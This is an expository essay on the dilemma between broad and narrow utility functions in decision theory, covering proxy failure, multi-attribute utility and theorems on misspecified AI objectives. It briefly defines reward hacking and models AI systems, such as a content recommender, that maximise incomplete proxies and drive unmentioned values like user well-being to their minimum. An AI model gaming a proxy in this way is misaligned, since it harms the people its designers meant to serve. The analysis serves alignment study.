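# Broad and Narrow Utility Functions: A Dilemma for Applying Decision Theory

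## The dilemma and the decision theory behind it

Decision theory is the formal study of how someone should choose among options, given what they value and how likely they think each outcome is. Its standard rule is to give every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and choose the option with the highest number on average. Economists have used this rule to explain why people buy insurance, and many moral philosophers use it to work out what people ought to do, as Johanna Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*. The assignment of numbers to outcomes is called a utility function. Decision theorists tell people to maximise a utility function but mostly do not tell them which one.

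Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that this gap is harder to fill than it looks, because anyone who wants to apply decision theory to a real problem faces a dilemma. A utility function that captures everything a person cares about is too complicated to write down, but one simple enough to write down leaves things out. Someone who keeps maximising the simpler function will, under conditions Neth finds plausible, end up worse off by their own standards.

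### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it. The two states of the world, which she can't control, are rain and no rain. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she gets wet when it rains and walks dry and unburdened when it doesn't.

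Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and her utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for dry but carrying, and 10 for dry and free. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum, over all the outcomes *o*, of the probability of the outcome given the act times its utility:

EU(*A*) = Σ P_A(*o*) × U(*o*)

Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take it.

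The numbers have to carry more information than a ranking. Replace 0, 5 and 10 with 2, 4 and 8, which put the outcomes in the same order, and the verdict flips:

| Utilities | Wet | Dry, carrying | Dry, free | EU of taking | EU of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second set | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| First set, tripled, plus 7 | 7 | 22 | 37 | 22 | 19 |

The two sets differ in the gaps between their numbers. In the first set, carrying the umbrella is 5 better than getting wet, and walking dry without it is 5 better than carrying it, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever rain is more likely than not. In the second set, the gaps are 2 and 4. The nuisance of carrying the umbrella now counts twice as much as getting wet, so it is worth taking only if the chance of rain exceeds two-thirds. At a 60% chance of rain, the umbrella is therefore worth taking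 under the first set but not under the second.

The last row triples every number in the first set and adds 7, which changes both expected utilities but not which is larger. The same holds for any change of the form *au* + *b* with *a* above zero, called a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example. Utility numbers therefore have no natural unit and no natural zero. Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, says that the zero point is not a "real" fact about someone's utilities, and for the same reason it means nothing to call one outcome "twice as good" as another. Comparisons between gaps in utility are meaningful, because these transformations multiply every gap by the same factor.

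When Neth speaks of a "true" utility function, he needs only a family of functions that are rescaled and shifted versions of one another, not a single correct set of numbers. For some of his results, he needs even less.

Theorists have changed their minds about where the utility numbers come from. In Buchak's history, the first formal theory used money. Blaise Pascal, working out how gamblers should divide the stakes of an interrupted game, valued each player's position at its average payout. That function is easy to write down, since the utility of *x* dollars is *x*. But it makes a hungry person indifferent between keeping their last dollar and staking it on an even chance of two. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed using the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. That was still a single formula for everybody. Because people want different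 things, many of which are not money, later theorists gave each person their own function and let it take any outcome as input.

These changes made the utility function a more believable measure of value but much harder to write out. Buchak allows that a person's utility function may now be opaque even to that person, so theorists infer it from the person's preferences. Theorists also stopped saying what the function should contain. On Thoma's account, expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but prescribes no particular ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the result as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about appropriate values. That is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but it is less helpful to someone who has to make a decision.

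### Broad and narrow utility functions

Neth's example is a university department that wants to do good research. An outcome's *true utility* is how good it is by everything the decision-maker cares about. For the department, true utility depends on how many papers its members publish and on how significant and original those papers are. Because significance is hard to measure and papers are easy to count, the department tries to raise its paper count. The count is a *proxy*, a simpler function that someone maximises in place of true utility.

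At first this works, and research improves as the number rises. But staff time is limited, so eventually the easiest way to add a paper is to spend less time making papers good, and the department starts sending journals many variations on the same article. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Neth calls this *proxy failure*, which happens when maximising a proxy eventually lowers true utility. He takes the term from John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*.

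Two related terms come up often. *Goodhart's law*, from economics, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward hacking*, from machine learning, happens when a system maximises a simplified reward function and so behaves in ways its designers did not expect and usually do not want.

The dilemma depends on a distinction between two kinds of utility function, which applies beyond the example of the department. A *broad utility function* is sensitive to many features of the world. A feature is any aspect of the world that affects how good things are. Because a broad function takes in so much, it is plausible as a measure of value, but nobody can write it out and calculate with it. A *narrow utility function* is sensitive to only a few features, such as money. People can write it down and use it, but it is a less plausible measure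 of value, "at least for most of us", as Neth puts it. Someone who cared only about money would lose nothing by maximising it.

Utility functions can be more or less broad or narrow, and no particular number of features separates the two. The argument depends on whether the function leaves out something that affects true utility. In the formal model that Neth uses, true utility depends on *n* features and the proxy depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*.

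The model places few limits on what true utility can include. The value can be moral, aesthetic or in a person's own interest, and someone who cares about fairness or justice can count those too. But the model assumes that there is a right way to trade one feature against another, which is disputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine. There may be no good answer to which life contains more good, yet assigning utilities to the two lives forces a comparison. Neth sets this problem aside because his own arises even if there is a right way to make these trade-offs.

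### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the dilemma runs as follows.

1. To apply decision theory to a real problem, someone needs a utility function to maximise.
2. That function is either broad or narrow.
3. Nobody can write down a broad utility function, so nobody can use one.
4. Maximising a narrow utility function eventually lowers true utility.
5. So neither kind of function will serve as it stands.

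These premises need different kinds of support. The premise that applying the theory requires a utility function is a claim about what "applying" means, and it is true of only some uses of decision theory. Thoma distinguishes an action-guiding use, in which a person works through the calculation in order to decide, from a normative use, in which someone judges whether an action was rational. An action can be rational by the theory's standard even if the agent never calculated anything. For example, a head of department who hires well by instinct needs no utility function. Thoma points out that the theory could be a good standard of judgement and a bad guide to action. Neth is concerned with maximisation as a procedure for deciding. He has in mind cost-benefit analysis, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), and the designers of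 AI systems, who often train a system to maximise some score and so have to choose the score.

Every utility function is either broad or narrow almost by definition, if "narrow" means leaving out something that matters. An exception is a function that includes every feature but weighs them wrongly, and Neth acknowledges that his model does not cover such proxies.

The claim that nobody can write down a broad utility function is empirical. It depends on how complicated human values are and how much of what people value they can measure, and no theorem proves it. Neth asserts it more than he argues for it, and he hedges by saying that people "typically" cannot do it and that the true function is intractable "in many cases". Someone might be able to write one down for a sufficiently small problem.

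The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, where resources are limited, maximising a proxy such as a narrow utility function pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. Whether people end up worse off than when they started is an empirical question that depends on how much those features matter and how much of them there was to lose.

Neth's claim is about what happens eventually, at the end point of maximising a proxy, and he is explicit that a proxy can improve matters for a good while before that. He also says that we can't infer how fast the trouble arrives without further assumptions about the route the optimiser takes. He considers John Maynard Keynes's line "in the long run we are all dead" as an objection to his own argument, and replies that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. This is a fair warning,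 but it doesn't help the department tell whether this year's push for more papers is still helping or has already stopped, and Neth grants that knowing when a proxy is failing is a hard problem in general.

The long run in the model depends on how far someone has pushed the proxy towards its maximum, not on how many years have passed. A department that does little to raise its paper count might use that count as a proxy for decades without doing much harm. Neth expects AI systems to reach the long run more readily, because developers often train them with a great deal of optimisation pressure (roughly, how hard and how far a system searches for higher scores). He adds that the damage could be greater because so many people may use the same system.

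### A parallel in inductive logic

Neth compares this kind of gap between a formal theory and its use to an earlier one in philosophy. In the 1940s, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel were building systems of inductive logic to calculate how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Nelson Goodman (1946) objected in *A Query on Confirmation* that the results depend on which predicates one uses.

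Suppose, he wrote, that someone has drawn a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE day, the day the Second World War ended in Europe, and every marble was red. Everyone expects the next one to be red. Define a predicate *S* that is true of a marble if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are also *S*. By the same formal rules, the evidence supports the prediction that the hundredth marble will be *S*, which means that it will not be red. The calculation is correct, but nobody would reason with *S*, and the system contains no rule against doing so.

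The paper's second example is numerical. A machine has tossed out ninety-six balls, and every third ball, and no other, has been red. The prediction is that the next three will be non-red, non-red, red. If each toss is treated as a separate item, the degree of support for this prediction, on Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's version of the theory, is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. If each run of three tosses is treated as one item, all thirty-two items so far have had the property "non-red, non-red, red", so the degree of support is 1. The observations and the prediction are the same in both cases. Goodman concluded that Carnap and the others had produced an "ingenious and valuable logico-mathematical apparatus", but that it could not be used until someone discovered which predicates to apply it to.

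Carnap replied in 1947 by setting conditions that a language must meet before anyone applies his logic to it. According to MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, the basic predicates must be logically independent of one another and stand for simple properties, which cannot be analysed into parts. The language must also be able to express every purely qualitative property. Goodman's *S*, which includes a date, is not simple and so cannot be basic. Goodman answered that he could make no sense of a property's being simple in itself, since whether a property can be analysed depends on the method of analysis, much as whether a body is moving depends on the frame of reference. A year later Carnap confessed to "a rather uneasy feeling" about the idea. He continued to treat the choice of language as a problem for *applied* inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia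 of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Neth reads Carnap's reply to Goodman as agreement that inductive logic also needs a theory of how to apply it.

The utility function plays the role in decision theory that the predicate plays in induction. A department that maximises its publication count maximises correctly, just as someone who projects *S* does the arithmetic correctly, and the formal theory gives neither of them a reason to start from something else. But decision theory is worse off in one respect. Everyone can see that "red" is the right predicate for the marbles and can use it, even though, as Goodman complained, nobody could state the general rule behind the choice. The department may know that it wants significant and original work and still have no function to maximise.

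Those who want to keep using decision theory can try to obey its axioms without writing down a utility function, or restrict the decision to a simplified "small world". They can also change the proxy over time, use several proxies at once, or limit how hard they optimise a proxy. Another option is to treat true utility as unknown and try to learn it.

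## Why broad utility functions cannot be written down

Neth's claim that people typically can't write down a broad utility function could mean several things. There may be too many outcomes to list, or some features may be impossible to measure. People may hold values that they can't put into words, or their values may not be settled enough for any single function to describe them. More time or better instruments would help with only some of these problems.

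### Too many outcomes to list

The most direct way to write down a utility function is to list every outcome with a number beside it. The standard way to find the numbers in decision analysis is to set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, then offer the person a choice between a third outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The utility of the third outcome is the *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two.

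Each outcome needs its own comparison, and the number of outcomes grows quickly with the number of features. A decision with ten features, each at one of five levels, has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible outcomes. Someone making one comparison a minute without sleeping would need more than eighteen years, and an eleventh such feature would raise that to about ninety-three. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, call such a list infeasible in most practical applications. They also doubt that people can compare whole outcomes with more than a handful of features, which means many of the answers might be of little use.

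But nobody needs the list if the function has enough structure. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, studies when a function of many features breaks up into simpler pieces. The simplest result is the additive form:

U(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀) = *k*₁*u*₁(*x*₁) + … + *k*₁₀*u*₁₀(*x*₁₀)

Each *u* scores the levels of one feature, and each *k* is that feature's weight. Ten features with five levels each need 50 scores and 10 weights, so about 60 numbers replace a separate utility for each of the nearly ten million combinations.

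The additive form is correct only for someone whose preferences satisfy *additive independence*, which means that their choice between two gambles depends only on the chances each gives for each feature separately, not on which levels occur together. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, discusses a case where this fails. A person assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither. One gamble gives all four combinations an equal chance. Another gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither. Each gamble offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so additive independence would require indifference. But the expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, so the person prefers the second gamble. Wealth adds 3 to a healthy life and only 1 to a sick one, so no single score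 for wealth fits both cases. If having both were worth 3 instead of 5, wealth would add 1 in either case and the additive form would fit.

This failure turns out to be cheap to fix. Let *h* and *w* be 1 when the person has health or wealth and 0 otherwise. Then (1 + 2*h*)(1 + *w*) − 1 gives all four utilities. It is an example of the multiplicative form, which needs no more information than the additive one, as Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, points out. Other forms allow for more complicated interactions but need more numbers:

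| Form of the function | What it assumes | Numbers needed for ten features at five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Only the separate chances for each feature matter | 60 |
| Multiplicative | Preferences among gambles over any group of features stay the same whatever the levels of the rest | 60 |
| Generalised additive, with nine overlapping pairs | Features interact only within those pairs | 225 |
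| Multilinear | Preferences among gambles over any single feature stay the same whatever the levels of the rest | 1,073 |
| Full list | Nothing | 9,765,625 |

The multilinear form has 50 scores and 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) weights. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) treats it as impractical to assess them all and develops ways to reason with a partly known function.

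Real preferences may violate even the weaker conditions. The additive and multiplicative forms both require that a comparison between two options never depend on features the options share, and *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes this as a strong condition that people's preferences do not always meet. A university department's preferences could easily violate it. The department might welcome ten more papers if the work is original but consider them a nuisance if they are copies of one another. Whether it prefers more papers then depends on their originality. Of the forms in the table, only the full list or a form that scores papers and originality together can represent this preference.

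Analysts have nonetheless written down functions that work. Keeney reports that Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land under various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They compared each pilot's function with his choices between forty pairs of situations, and judged the results satisfactory. For his doctorate, Keeney assessed the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital, based on the percentage of blood requests the hospital couldn't meet and the percentage of blood that went out of date.

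These successes support Neth's premise more than they undermine it. Safe landing also depends on wind and other aircraft, which the study of pilots held at a standard level. The researchers included only three features in the function, so it was narrow in Neth's sense. Someone who used it to choose landings in variable winds would be maximising a proxy.

A decision-maker may also be able to decide without the whole utility function. Braziunas and Boutilier used a program that chose each question by how much the answer would improve the decision. On a problem with 26 variables, it was fast enough to use in conversation with a person. But the program still had to be given beforehand which features mattered and which ones interacted.

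### Features nobody can measure

A department can't use a formula that includes "originality" if it can't tell how original its options are. Neth gives this as the main reason people use proxies.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the difficulty would remain even with a complete list of features. He imagines a shopper with 24 criteria for a product and asks what quantity could express its elegance or its safety. The shopper would also have to decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and whether the criteria simply add up.

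Part of this objection can be answered, because utility theory doesn't need a physical unit of elegance. The shopper could describe five levels of elegance in words, look at examples, and answer questions about gambles between them, just as the pilots did for visibility. The shopper's answers would supply the scores and the weights. These might be rough, but that alone wouldn't make the function impossible to write down.

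It is harder to know which level an option will reach. A panel can grade a paper's originality this year, but the paper's significance may not be clear for decades. Heylighen observes that no simple metric could have identified the importance of Darwin's or Turing's work in advance. A department has to decide whom to hire before the significance of the candidates' work is clear. Decision theory lets the department use probabilities in place of the missing facts, but it needs evidence to base them on, and that evidence tends to come from the citation and publication counts the department was trying to avoid.

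### Values people cannot put into words

Heylighen's central claim is that most human values are implicit. People rely on these values without noticing, so they can't state them fully or accurately enough for anyone to program. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold because he valued wealth, but he didn't think to mention that he also valued eating and embracing his family.

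Language adds another difficulty, because any verbal description of an economic situation is incomplete, as Piermont and Pivato (2024) observe in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*. Someone may prefer a banana to an apple, then change their mind on learning that the apple is a crisp Gala and the banana is over-ripe and dented. More detail could reverse the preference again. Piermont and Pivato argue that for many outcomes there is always more relevant detail to add, so an analyst can identify a person's preferences only as far as the analyst can describe the options.

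However, they also prove that an analyst can work out a person's ranking of the underlying outcomes from how the person ranks descriptions, even though no description picks out a single outcome. This holds if the person judges each description by the worst outcome that fits it and meets two consistency conditions. But the theorem assumes a complete ranking of the descriptions, so someone still has to produce one.

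Heylighen goes further and says that a complete utility function is physically impossible to compute, because interacting variables in an open environment produce more possible outcomes than any computer could examine. But a function can be written without examining every outcome it covers. An additive function of a thousand features at five levels each covers 5¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, a number with 699 digits, but it needs only 6,000 numbers, and a laptop can compute the utility of any one outcome immediately. Finding the best outcome may still be hopeless in some problems. The function would be out of reach only if the features interacted so heavily that no compact form fit. Heylighen believes they do, since he says that nobody can assess their effects independently, but the number of outcomes can't establish this.

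People act on their implicit values, so someone might infer those values from behaviour or text without asking anyone to state them. Even then, the values might not be consistent enough for one utility function to describe them.

### Values that are not settled

A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. It can't contain a cycle in which *A* is better than *B*, *B* is better than *C*, and *C* is better than *A*. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that strong human intuitions about ethics produce such cycles.

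His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest theorem he reports is due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. With invented numbers for how well each life goes, it runs as follows:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | One million people, each with welfare 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, plus a vast number of people at 1 |
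| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as in Q, all at 3 |

- Q is at least as good as P. Everyone in P became better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living.
- R is at least as good as Q, provided that Q contains enough people at 1. Equality, and a gain for the vast majority, outweigh the loss to a few.
- S is better than R, because everyone in S is better off than everyone in R.
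- P is at least as good as S. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and P is such a population.

S is better than R, which is at least as good as Q, which is at least as good as P, which is at least as good as S. S would then have to be better than itself, so no utility function can respect all four judgements.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems and rigid bureaucracies making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use objective functions "in the strict mathematical sense", meaning functions that rank every pair of outcomes. Learning the function from human feedback wouldn't help, in his view, because the same theorem would apply to any complete ranking learned that way. He would let a system treat some pairs as incomparable, or assign probabilities to which outcome is better. Neither option fully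 removes the conflict. With probabilities, he proves that in a cycle of *n* steps, at least one judgement has at least a 1/*n* chance of being violated, which is 25% for the cycle above.

Arrhenius's theorem still allows us to write down a function of populations, such as "add up everyone's welfare". But this function ranks S above P once S is large enough, which breaks the fourth judgement. The theorem shows that every function must break at least one of the judgements, and some philosophers think we should give one up. Eckersley mentions Michael Huemer, who defends the view that a huge population of barely worthwhile lives can be better than a smaller, happy one. Eckersley replies that adopting any such view would be irresponsible while people remain so uncertain and divided.

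That is a good reason for a software designer not to settle the question for everyone else, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer. Someone can be torn between two options even when one is better, and a strong intuition can be mistaken. Eckersley says that his probabilistic approach is compatible with a correct ranking that nobody knows. If such a ranking exists, so does a broad function, and the obstacle to writing it down is ignorance or disagreement.

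If there is no correct ranking, there is no complete true utility function to write down, which is a deeper problem than Neth's premise. The dilemma would then have to be restated in terms of a ranking with gaps. Neth's strongest results could still hold, since he notes that one of his conditions doesn't require a complete order. Preferences with gaps may also give people another way to use decision theory.

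It is uncertain how often such conflicts arise. A department choosing between papers and originality, for example, isn't deciding how many people will exist. Eckersley expects similar impossibility results for conflicts between wellbeing, freedom, knowledge and fairness, but apart from some early results on fairness, this is a conjecture. Eckersley suggests that theorists have found more of these results for wellbeing because they have studied it mathematically for longer.

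### How much information a safe objective needs

Even if the values are settled, a designer might be unable to convey enough of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalize this worry as a theorem about bits, where one bit is the most information a yes-or-no answer can carry.

In their model, the designer sends an AI system a message about true utility, which the system uses to construct a proxy. The message could be computer code, a set of written principles or a large collection of human choices between outcomes. The system then learns how its environment works and does whatever scores highest on the proxy. The message must have at least as many bits as the *mutual information* between true utility and the proxy, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

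The theorem concerns safety, which is less demanding than accuracy. A proxy counts as safe if maximising it yields an expected true utility of at least some threshold *V*. The threshold lies between two baselines. The higher one is what a system achieves when it knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower one is what happens when a very capable system maximises an arbitrary objective, which may mean rearranging the world for no reason anyone cares about. The bound is:

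bits ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*V* ‖ *b*)

where D(*V* ‖ *b*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the baseline term, the average true utility from maximising an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. The factor D measures the information needed to reach *V* when an uninformed choice of objective would reach only *b*. It grows as good outcomes become rarer. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits.

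The other factor depends on *attainability*, the average chance, across the environments a capable system might face, that the system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. In the formula, *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If *p* is one in a billion, the bound is 2.33 × 1,000,000,000, or about 2.3 billion bits.

The two factors multiply because the designer has to specify the proxy before anyone knows what will be possible. Suppose outcomes fall into four equally likely groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The system will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must rank a good outcome highest in every group. If information about one group reveals nothing about the others, the designer must supply the 2.33 bits four times. If attainability is one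 in a billion, the designer needs a contingency plan of about a billion outcomes, each of which requires its own 2.33 bits.

2.3 billion bits is a modest amount of data, about 290 megabytes, but collecting it from people is harder. One person answering a yes-or-no question every ten seconds without a break would need about 740 years to provide it. A million people could do it in six and a half hours each. On these numbers, a safe proxy would take a lot of work but may be possible.

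Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They consider a system that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They say that describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how hard it is to pick out *any* safe outcome, not on the length of its description. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about seven bits are enough, however long the record. The paper only takes *b* to be close to zero, but for D to reach a single terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, *b* would have to be roughly 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

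The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one gives no information about any other. Two records of a company's software that differ by a single line in a log would then be as unrelated in value as a normal year and a blackout. Such a function is a table of random entries, so nobody can summarise it. Additive utility is the opposite extreme, where 60 numbers fix the value of almost ten million outcomes. Human values surely lie somewhere between these extremes, and the amount of information needed to convey them depends on where they lie.

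Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and address it with a second theorem. They group outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but *p* is now the chance of reaching *some* outcome in a cell. This handles the two nearly identical records, which can share a cell. But learning the value of one cell still reveals nothing about the others, so a designer who has explained why one kind of blackout is bad must start again with the next kind.

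The paper argues that the contingency plan could stay just as long, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If that holds exactly, a cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. The size of the bound depends heavily on this correlation. If a cell instead contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than four. Neither extreme is realistic, and the paper leaves the cases between them to future work.

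The bound also applies only when the designer fixes the proxy in advance and the system then maximises it without restraint. The same authors prove that a proxy carrying little information can still be useful if something limits the system's capability.

### Practical limits and limits of principle

The length of the list is only a practical limit when features interact little, because the function can then be written in a compact form. If they interact heavily, no compact form exists, and with a few dozen features no conceivable effort would be enough to write the function down. Measurement is also mostly a practical limit, except when the facts that determine an outcome's value become known only after the decision. Somebody might notice any particular unspoken value and write it down, but if Piermont and Pivato are right that more relevant detail can always be added to a description, no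 finite text could be complete.

Marklund and colleagues show that, in their model, it is impossible in principle to specify a safe proxy with fewer bits than their bound requires. Whether that bound is prohibitive for real designers is an empirical question about how far values generalise. Unsettled values set a limit in principle only if some comparisons have no right answer.

Neth's dilemma would arise even if broad utility functions could be written down in principle. A department deciding whom to hire this spring has to use a function it can write down by then, and a practical obstacle is enough to ensure that the function will leave something out.

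## When maximising a narrow utility function lowers true utility

A department that maximises its paper count ignores originality, but this may do little harm if originality stays the same. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of what happens to the things a proxy leaves out when a designer gives an AI system an incomplete objective. Neth applies the same model to anyone who maximises a proxy.

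### The model

In the model, a state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature has a lowest possible value. True utility rises whenever one feature rises while the others stay the same, so each feature is something people want more of. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. Neth calls this a *subset proxy* and the features it leaves out *unmentioned features*.

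Resources are limited, so not every state is feasible. Each state has a cost, which also rises when any feature increases. A state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit and no feature is below its lower bound. Someone who has reached the limit can raise one feature only by lowering another.

Maximising the proxy means moving from a starting state through other feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model doesn't restrict the route in any other way.

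The decision-maker can change these states, unlike the weather in the umbrella example, and there is no uncertainty about them. Neth suggests adding uncertainty by letting each number stand for the expected value of a feature. A department choosing between two job candidates would then compare their expected number of papers and expected originality. This would miss preferences about combinations of features, such as wanting extra papers only if they turn out to be original.

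Neth's numerical example has two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*. The limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. Because beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is *x* alone.

Because of the exponents, increasing a feature uses more units the more of it there already is. Raising *x* from 2 to 3 uses 4 of the 20 units, and raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8. The best feasible state therefore splits the units equally, with *x* and *y* both at about 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64.

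Suppose the starting state is (3, 3), which is worth 6 and uses 16 units. The decision-maker first spends the 4 spare units on *x*, then keeps raising *x* by giving up *y*:

| State (*x*, *y*) | Units used | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first true utility rises with the proxy, because the decision-maker has resources to spare. Once these run out, each gain in *x* means giving up some *y*, and the amount given up keeps growing. At (3.58, 3), a small gain in *x* loses one and a half times as much *y*. At (4, 2) it loses four times as much, and just before the end nineteen times as much. Because *x* and *y* count equally towards true utility, all of these trades lower it while raising the proxy.

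### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

The example ends with *y* at its lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if maximising a subset proxy converges to a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state.

The proxy can't reach its maximum while some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly frees resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. Those resources can then be used to increase a feature that the proxy does depend on. If the increase is small enough, the new state is within the limit and has a higher proxy score. At (4, 2), for example, lowering *y* to 1.9 frees 0.27 units, which is enough to raise *x* to about 4.02. The same move is available until *y* reaches 0.

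This proof uses no assumptions about true utility, so the theorem alone can't establish that maximising the proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result "may not even be suboptimal".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of four features, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If no feature can fall below zero, the best state has each feature at 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy puts revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the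 system from a state with high diversity and well-being. True utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. It also ends below the start for every other pair of features in the proxy. But if the starting state had been worth less than 14.14, the same procedure would have ended in a gain.

### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to know when harm is guaranteed. Their answer depends on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*, which requires that, for every number *u*, the set of states that are within the cost limit and worth at least *u* is compact. Such a set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. So someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that exceed the cost limit or are worth less than *u*. The condition ignores the lower bounds on features, so checking it means imagining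 that features could fall forever.

Compactness holds in the running example. The limit keeps *x* and *y* each below about 4.32, so in a state worth at least *u*, neither can be lower than *u* − 4.32.

It fails in another of Neth's examples, where the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. At the limit, each extra unit of *y* requires giving up one unit of *x* but is worth twice as much, so the trade always raises true utility. If *x* can't fall below 0, maximising *y* leads to (0, 5), worth 10. If *x* can fall to −5, it leads to (−5, 10), worth 15. In both cases, maximising the proxy leads to the best feasible state.

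The examples differ in that the trades get worse in one and stay the same in the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given two technical conditions, Compactness holds if the true utility each feature adds per unit of cost keeps falling and approaches zero as the feature grows.

Their theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for any number *u*, any subset proxy and any unmentioned feature, there is a threshold such that fully maximising the proxy brings true utility to *u* or lower if the feature's lower bound is below the threshold. Neth's restatement has "some unmentioned feature" instead of any, so it is weaker than the original.

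The running example shows how the proof works. Let *u* be 0, and ignore the lower bound on *y* for now. Among states within the limit that are worth at least 0, the one with the most *x* has *x* at about 4.32 and *y* at about −4.32. Compactness guarantees that there is such a state. But if *y* can fall a little further, that frees resources for a little more *x*, so the highest possible *x* must be in a state worth less than 0. The threshold for *u* = 0 is therefore about −4.32, and a lower *u* has a lower threshold. For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that Compactness fails and construct a proxy and a route along which true utility keeps returning to some fixed level, however far the proxy rises.

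Neth makes two objections to using this theorem as an account of proxy failure. The first is that the theorem guarantees harm only if lower bounds are low enough, and they might not be. In the running example, *y* can't fall below 0, so maximising *x* always ends at a true utility of 4.25. Someone who starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, therefore gains. If *y* could fall to −0.3, maximising *x* would end at a true utility of 3.96, and the same person would lose.

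Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement when they discuss the theorem, but in their introduction they write that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy, from any initial state, eventually leaves people "arbitrarily worse off". If every feature has a fixed lower bound, true utility can't fall below its value when all the features are at their minimums. How bad that would be varies. For example, an unoriginal paper may be worth nothing, while a fabricated one can mislead other researchers for years.

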